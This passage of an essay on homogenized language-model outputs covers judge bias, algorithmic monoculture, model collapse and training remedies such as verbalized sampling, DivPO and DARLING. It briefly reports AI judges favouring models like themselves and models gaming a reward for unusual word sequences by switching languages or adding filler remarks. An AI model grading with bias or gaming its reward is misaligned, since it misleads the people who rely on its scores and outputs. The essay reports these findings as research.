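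Goel and colleagues saw this bias when nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may be more or less biased.

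Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialized in a task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above their teachers' 79.2. They gained most on tasks where teacher and student initially made different mistakes. The link between these differences and the gains was much weaker, though still significant, once the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy between teacher and student. They couldn't show that the differences caused the gains, since nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

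### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

In farming, a monoculture usually does well until a new pest or disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

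Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A good ranking puts them in the right order. A bad one overlooks the best candidate and puts that person last, behind the other two. Each firm's recruiter produces a good ranking 80 percent of the time, independently of the other's, and the algorithm does so 95 percent of the time. The average values of the firms' hires are then:

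| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 7.30 | 7.30 | 14.60 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 7.83 | 7.08 | 14.90 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.25 | 7.25 | 14.50 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than they did with their less accurate recruiters. Each recruiter misses the best candidate 20 percent of the time, so two recruiters working independently both miss that candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The shared algorithm misses that candidate for both firms 5 percent of the time.

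This closely matches hidden harm, because each firm can see that the algorithm is more accurate but not what the other's recruiter would have found. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such losses could continue at a low level without a crisis to draw attention to them. However, the losses in their examples are small. In one with three firms, average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms, the total falls by about 4 percent. If the algorithm in the table above were right more than 96 percent of the time, sharing it would be better than using separate recruiters.

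Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) replies to the worry that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm may change who is unemployed, but not how many people are. Firms could also combine their separate methods into one shared ranking. In the researchers' simulations, this ranking chose better candidates than the separate methods did, although collecting every firm's information might cost too much in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

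Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection, that a shared system may stop exploring too soon. Suppose a good option has a 20 percent chance of an unlucky start that makes a recommendation system drop it for good. With one system, everyone loses the option 20 percent of the time. With five independent systems, all five drop it only about 0.03 percent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for users who always choose what looks best so far. The problem is limited in hiring because two firms can't hire the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list. Nothing similar forces chatbot users to try different books or research ideas. But the problem shrinks if some users ignore the recommendations, or if the system occasionally tries something uncertain.

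Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions with real résumés and language models. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of old and new ones, but in this test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because those the model favoured received several offers and could choose.

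### Models trained on other models' text

Model collapse is the decline of models that learn from text written by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned several generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer kinds of text and became worse at predicting human writing. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

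When models are trained on other models' outputs, rare kinds of text can disappear by chance. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. A model trained only on that sample can't pass it on to the next model. This loss, part of what is called model collapse, can happen without optimizing for a metric. Training on a tuned model's outputs would probably speed it up, because they contain fewer kinds of text to begin with.

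How much diversity is lost depends on whether later models still train on the old data. Diversity here is the chance that two texts picked at random are of different kinds. In a simplified case, each generation's model copies the proportions in its training data perfectly and writes 100 texts. If each model trains only on the latest 100 texts, diversity falls by 1 percent per generation on average, and 63 percent of it is gone after 100 generations. If each model trains on all earlier texts, starting with 100 human ones, the total loss averages less than 1 percent however many generations follow, even though human texts make up less than 1 percent of the collection after 100 generations. This is because the early texts stay in the collection, and each new batch changes its proportions less than the one before.

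Experiments and more general proofs support this reply. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated text accumulated alongside human text instead of replacing it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second remedy, adding new human data in each round. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions even as the human share shrinks toward zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse very quickly despite accumulation.

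*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these results because researchers use "collapse" for two different problems. In the one it studies, a model stops improving as its data grows. The paper proves that this generally persists unless the generated share of the data becomes vanishingly small, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1 percent as enough to cause trouble. Similarly, if 1 percent of the answers in an opinion poll are fake, polling more people reduces the random error but not the error from the fakes. In the other problem, error grows without limit. *Position* (2025) explains that this happens when generated data replaces human data, but not when it is added to it. A developer would care about both problems, but only the growing error resembles a forest that yields less with each crop.

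### Text compared with soil

Like soil exhaustion, model collapse appears after the first generation, which does well on the soil or text it started with. But training a model doesn't use up the text the way a spruce crop uses up nutrients in the ground. A company that has stored human writing from before 2022 can reuse it for every future model. Keeping the old text helps later models much as leaving felling debris on the ground helped second crops of pine.

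Stored text doesn't contain new events, discoveries or slang, so developers also need people to keep writing. The supply of new human writing is easier to damage than stored text, as Schaeffer and colleagues' trouble in collecting human metaphors online suggests. If much new "human" writing comes from models, developers may not know how much model-written text they are adding to their data. This supply resembles the failing soil more closely than stored text does, though the damage is so far a concern and not a measured loss. Models have kept improving rapidly since AI text became common on the web, but other causes of improvement could be hiding some damage, as with growth in the German forests.

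### Which harms researchers have seen

| Evidence | Harm | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in tests of language models | Voting adds less when a model's answers are alike | 7 points instead of 15 at equal accuracy, in one comparison |
| Observed in tests of language models | AI judges give higher marks to models that share their mistakes | All nine judges tested |
| Proved or simulated | Firms hire worse candidates by sharing a more accurate algorithm | 4 percent or less in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples |
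| Shown in small experiments | Models decline when generated text replaces human text | Severe, but largely avoidable by keeping human text |
| Predicted | One fault affects many users of similar models at once | Unknown |
| Predicted | Developers run short of new human writing | Unknown |

The observed harms appear as soon as someone runs the test, and the tests measure scores, not losses to people who relied on the answers. The predicted failure of many systems at once would come later, and the corn blight of 1970 is a precedent for it. Kim's and Goel's figures on shared errors make such a failure more plausible, but they don't show how likely it is.

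Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from failures that go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement. Most of the losses from outputs becoming alike are of the second kind. A developer can sample several answers to one prompt, compare a tuned model's pass@k with its base model's, or check whether a judge model makes the same errors as the model it grades. These tests take hours or days, whereas nineteenth-century foresters had to wait decades for a second crop.

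## Whether variety can be restored

About a century ago, foresters in Saxony's Ore Mountains began putting beech back into pure spruce stands. They planted it in circular groups 10 to 25 metres across, with 40 to 50 metres between groups. They expected its leaves to improve the soil and its seedlings to turn the next generation into mixed forest, and were not growing it for timber.

At six sites, Axer and colleagues found young beeches growing as far as 69 metres from the nearest old one. Almost a quarter stood more than 20 metres away, farther than beechnuts fall, so birds and mice had probably carried the seed. The humus was 2.5 centimetres thick in the middle of a group of beeches and 3.8 centimetres thick 50 metres away, and the benefit had mostly faded by about 40 metres. The researchers compared soil at different distances, not the same soil before and after planting, so where foresters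 chose to plant may explain some of the difference.

Axer and colleagues expect the change to mixed forest to take several more decades. The spruce have not yet reached felling size. Deer also eat young beech, and fenced ground had about 3.4 times as many seedlings as unfenced ground with similar light and distance from old trees.

### Raising the temperature

Researchers can test a repair to a language model in days, so they have tried many. The simplest is to raise the sampling temperature. In theory, a higher temperature applied to whole answers could exactly reverse the effect of raters' preference for typical text. But models apply temperature word by word, which also makes mistakes more likely. At a high enough temperature, a wrong word that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 would come up about once in 100 words.

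In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues asked models to invent a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time, and raising the temperature sharply reduced the quality of its answers. In 10,000 answers, GPT-4o produced only about 255 different first names, 74 cities and 38 occupations.

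### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. In the paper of that name, Zhang and colleagues replaced "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that a tuned model gives its most typical response to any prompt, which is a very common joke when it is asked for one joke and a set of different jokes when it is asked for five. A user can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 10 percent.

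In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of asking for one answer at a time. For stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her bed. Verbalized sampling produced one story about an email from a friend and another about the last star going out.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking for a list. People rated the difference between pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

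| | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the probabilities added almost nothing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both kinds of list on questions with many known answers, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the known answers within 100 attempts, and adding probabilities reduced this to 87.2 percent. With Llama 8B, adding probabilities helped slightly.

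The effective number can also overstate variety, because a model that gave every user the same five jokes would still score 5. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that their method does more than repeat one list. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, and the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly named California and Texas.

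Asking for five answers at once somewhat lowered their quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided this when they reasoned first or gave their answers over several turns. In one test, the added variety also made for better training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions by each method, then trained small models on the questions and another model's solutions. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the small models' average accuracy from 32.8 to 30.6 percent. Questions from plain lists raised it to 34.3 percent, and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 percent.

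### Choosing rarer examples for preference tuning

Better prompts help only the people who use them, so other researchers have changed the training. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, is DPO with a different choice of training pairs. DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO contrasts the rarest answer near the top score with the most common answer near the bottom, so the model learns to favour answers that are both good and unusual.

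For the invented people, an average of 54 percent of the names, cities and occupations in valid answers were distinct after DivPO, compared with 24 percent before training and 9 percent after DPO. The paper reports the gain over DPO as 45.6 percent, but this is the difference in percentage points. Variety was more than six times as high after DivPO as after DPO.

Its other headline result, a 74.6 percent increase in story diversity for a 6.4 percent loss of quality, should be read with more caution because the "stories" were lists of five words that could appear in a story. When the researchers had an unmodified Llama model turn the lists into one-paragraph stories, the DivPO versions used only about 15 percent more distinct words than the DPO versions and scored about 2 percent lower on quality.

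### DARLING step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt. The experiments used eight, but four are enough for an example.
2. A classifier sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Suppose the prompt asks for a joke about programming, and two of the four jokes are puns on "bug".
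3. Each answer gets a distinctness score, the share of the other answers that differ from it. Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so it scores 2/3. The remaining jokes score 1.
4. A reward model scores the quality of each answer, and the program multiplies quality by distinctness.
5. The program subtracts the group's average from each product. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

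With made-up quality scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Joke | Quality | Distinctness | Product | Result from quality alone | Result with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Second "bug" pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| A different good joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| A different bad joke | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

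Training now raises the probability of the good joke that differs from the others the most, and still lowers the probability of the bad one. Unlike ordinary reward training, this method scores each answer partly by comparing it with the others, so it can detect repetition.

Llama-3.1-8B, already post-trained, averaged 5.28 distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.08, but DARLING raised it to 5.49. On a general test of quality, the model's win rate rose from 32 percent to 49 percent with ordinary training and to 55 percent with DARLING. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1 percent, slightly lower than the 33.9 percent for ordinary training.

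The diversity score accounts for only part of DARLING's improvement. Li and colleagues also changed how results are scaled, and the two changes worked much better together than separately. Ordinary training divides each result by the spread of scores in its group, which magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences. Dropping that division without adding the diversity score raised the win rate to 53 percent, a gain more than half as large as DARLING's, but barely improved variety. Adding the diversity score while keeping the division gave only 3.35 distinct answers.

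On competition mathematics, DARLING raised accuracy on single attempts by about 2 to 4 percentage points, and pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, by about 8 to 10. Variety and accuracy therefore don't have to conflict, at least in models of this size.

A score for variety can reward the wrong thing, just as a score for quality can. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, models working on mathematics switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so the benchmark may overstate DARLING's results. In one example, a user asked for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model said "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named three shops in four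 tries but added a paragraph of reasons each time.

### Changing the penalty, the reward or the examples

The KL penalty has one weight, β, for both variety and closeness to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to separate these terms. If λ is the weight on variety and β the weight on staying close to the reference model, the optimum becomes

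π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/λ) × exp(r(x,y)/λ)

In the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 while keeping β at 0.1 increases the effective number of answers from 1.4 to 2.5 and lowers the average reward from 0.98 to 0.90. Separate weights could also cancel the extra sharpening caused by raters' bias toward typical text, by setting λ to β + α, where α is the weight of that bias. A λ that is too large makes garbled text more likely, much as a high temperature does. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaced the usual penalty with other measures of divergence and found a similar trade-off. The usual penalty typically gave the best alignment but less variety.

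Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how common the answer is in the current group. If six of eight answers are A, two are B and all are equally good, each A earns 1.33 and each B earns 4. In their grid experiment with several equally good destinations, an agent trained this way used all of them. But the method aims to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward. The three answers above would then have probabilities of 42, 33 and 25 percent and an average reward of 0.83, slightly worse than before training. The method also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easier for destinations on a grid than for poems.

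More varied examples help at the imitation stage, as Skobelev and colleagues found with survey answers. They may also have helped Olmo 3's Instruct model, but the model lost that gain in later training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader examples may only delay the narrowing unless the later training changes too.

### Is the lost variety still in the model?

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, just by changing how people use a finished model. They argue that the loss is in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Their evidence is that blocking Think's written reasoning restored little variety. They did not try asking for lists or probabilities. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* tested changes to prompts and sampling on book reviews and code, and found them insufficient.

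*Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues instead that unconventional knowledge remains in the model but standard sampling hides it. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for this comes from comparing prompts at each stage of Tülu 3's training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45 percent. With the ordinary prompt, the score fell to 21 percent after SFT and 11 percent after DPO. With the verbalized sampling prompt, it stayed at about 30 percent, which recovered much of the loss but was still a third below the base model's score.

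These findings are compatible because training can remove an answer from a model's responses to one prompt but leave it available through another. Training can also make an answer very hard to get, as when Dierking and colleagues' models stopped following instructions to take the opposite side.

To measure how much variety is hidden and how much is lost, researchers could collect good answers from a base model and try to recover them after each stage of training, using ordinary prompts, requests for plain lists and verbalized sampling, with the same number of answers for each method. An answer that came back with a new prompt would have been hidden. If it came back only after retraining, it would have been lost for practical purposes. The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 would suit this test.

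Some newer methods combine both approaches by training a model to produce varied answers on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special markers in the prompt to select different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control and reports that this control preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

### How much variety a request needs

More variety isn't always an improvement. Jain and colleagues asked questions with one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, and sampled five answers to each. Higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers per question on average, so some of the answers were wrong.

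The paper's own method has the model classify the request, then tells it what kind of difference to aim for, such as a new point of view for a story. With this method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to one answer for each factual question. On mathematics problems, it produced two or three strategies, whereas general requests for diversity produced no real variety. The judges used the same definitions of difference as the prompts, which probably raised the method's scores.

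How much quality fell as variety increased depended on how quality was measured. A reward model scored GPT-4o's more varied sets of answers much lower, but the difference was negligible when language models graded the answers against a checklist written for each request. A reward model trained on the choices of people who like typical text would probably mark down unusual answers, so some of the reported losses in quality may be exaggerated. The trade-off was more noticeable for the smaller open models, which classified only about half of the requests correctly.

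### Repair times for forests, models and habits

A developer who has kept a base model can repeat the post-training with different examples or rewards. Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts, and Lanchantin and colleagues needed 1,000 training steps for their word lists. Companies replace their models within months anyway. The saved base model is like a complete seed bank, but it is ready to use, while a forester with the right seed still has to wait for the trees to grow.

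It is less certain that developers will restore variety. Researchers at Meta worked on DivPO, DARLING and Jain's classification of requests, but this work is experimental and doesn't show how Meta trains the assistants it releases. Users of a closed model can change their prompts, but they can't use its base version or retrain from it.

The effects on people may take longer to reverse than the effects on models, because developers can return to a saved earlier version of a model. A better model would not change the text that earlier ones have added to the web, or immediately change how people have learned to write. In Liu and colleagues' small experiment, students' ideas were still more alike a month after they lost access to ChatGPT.
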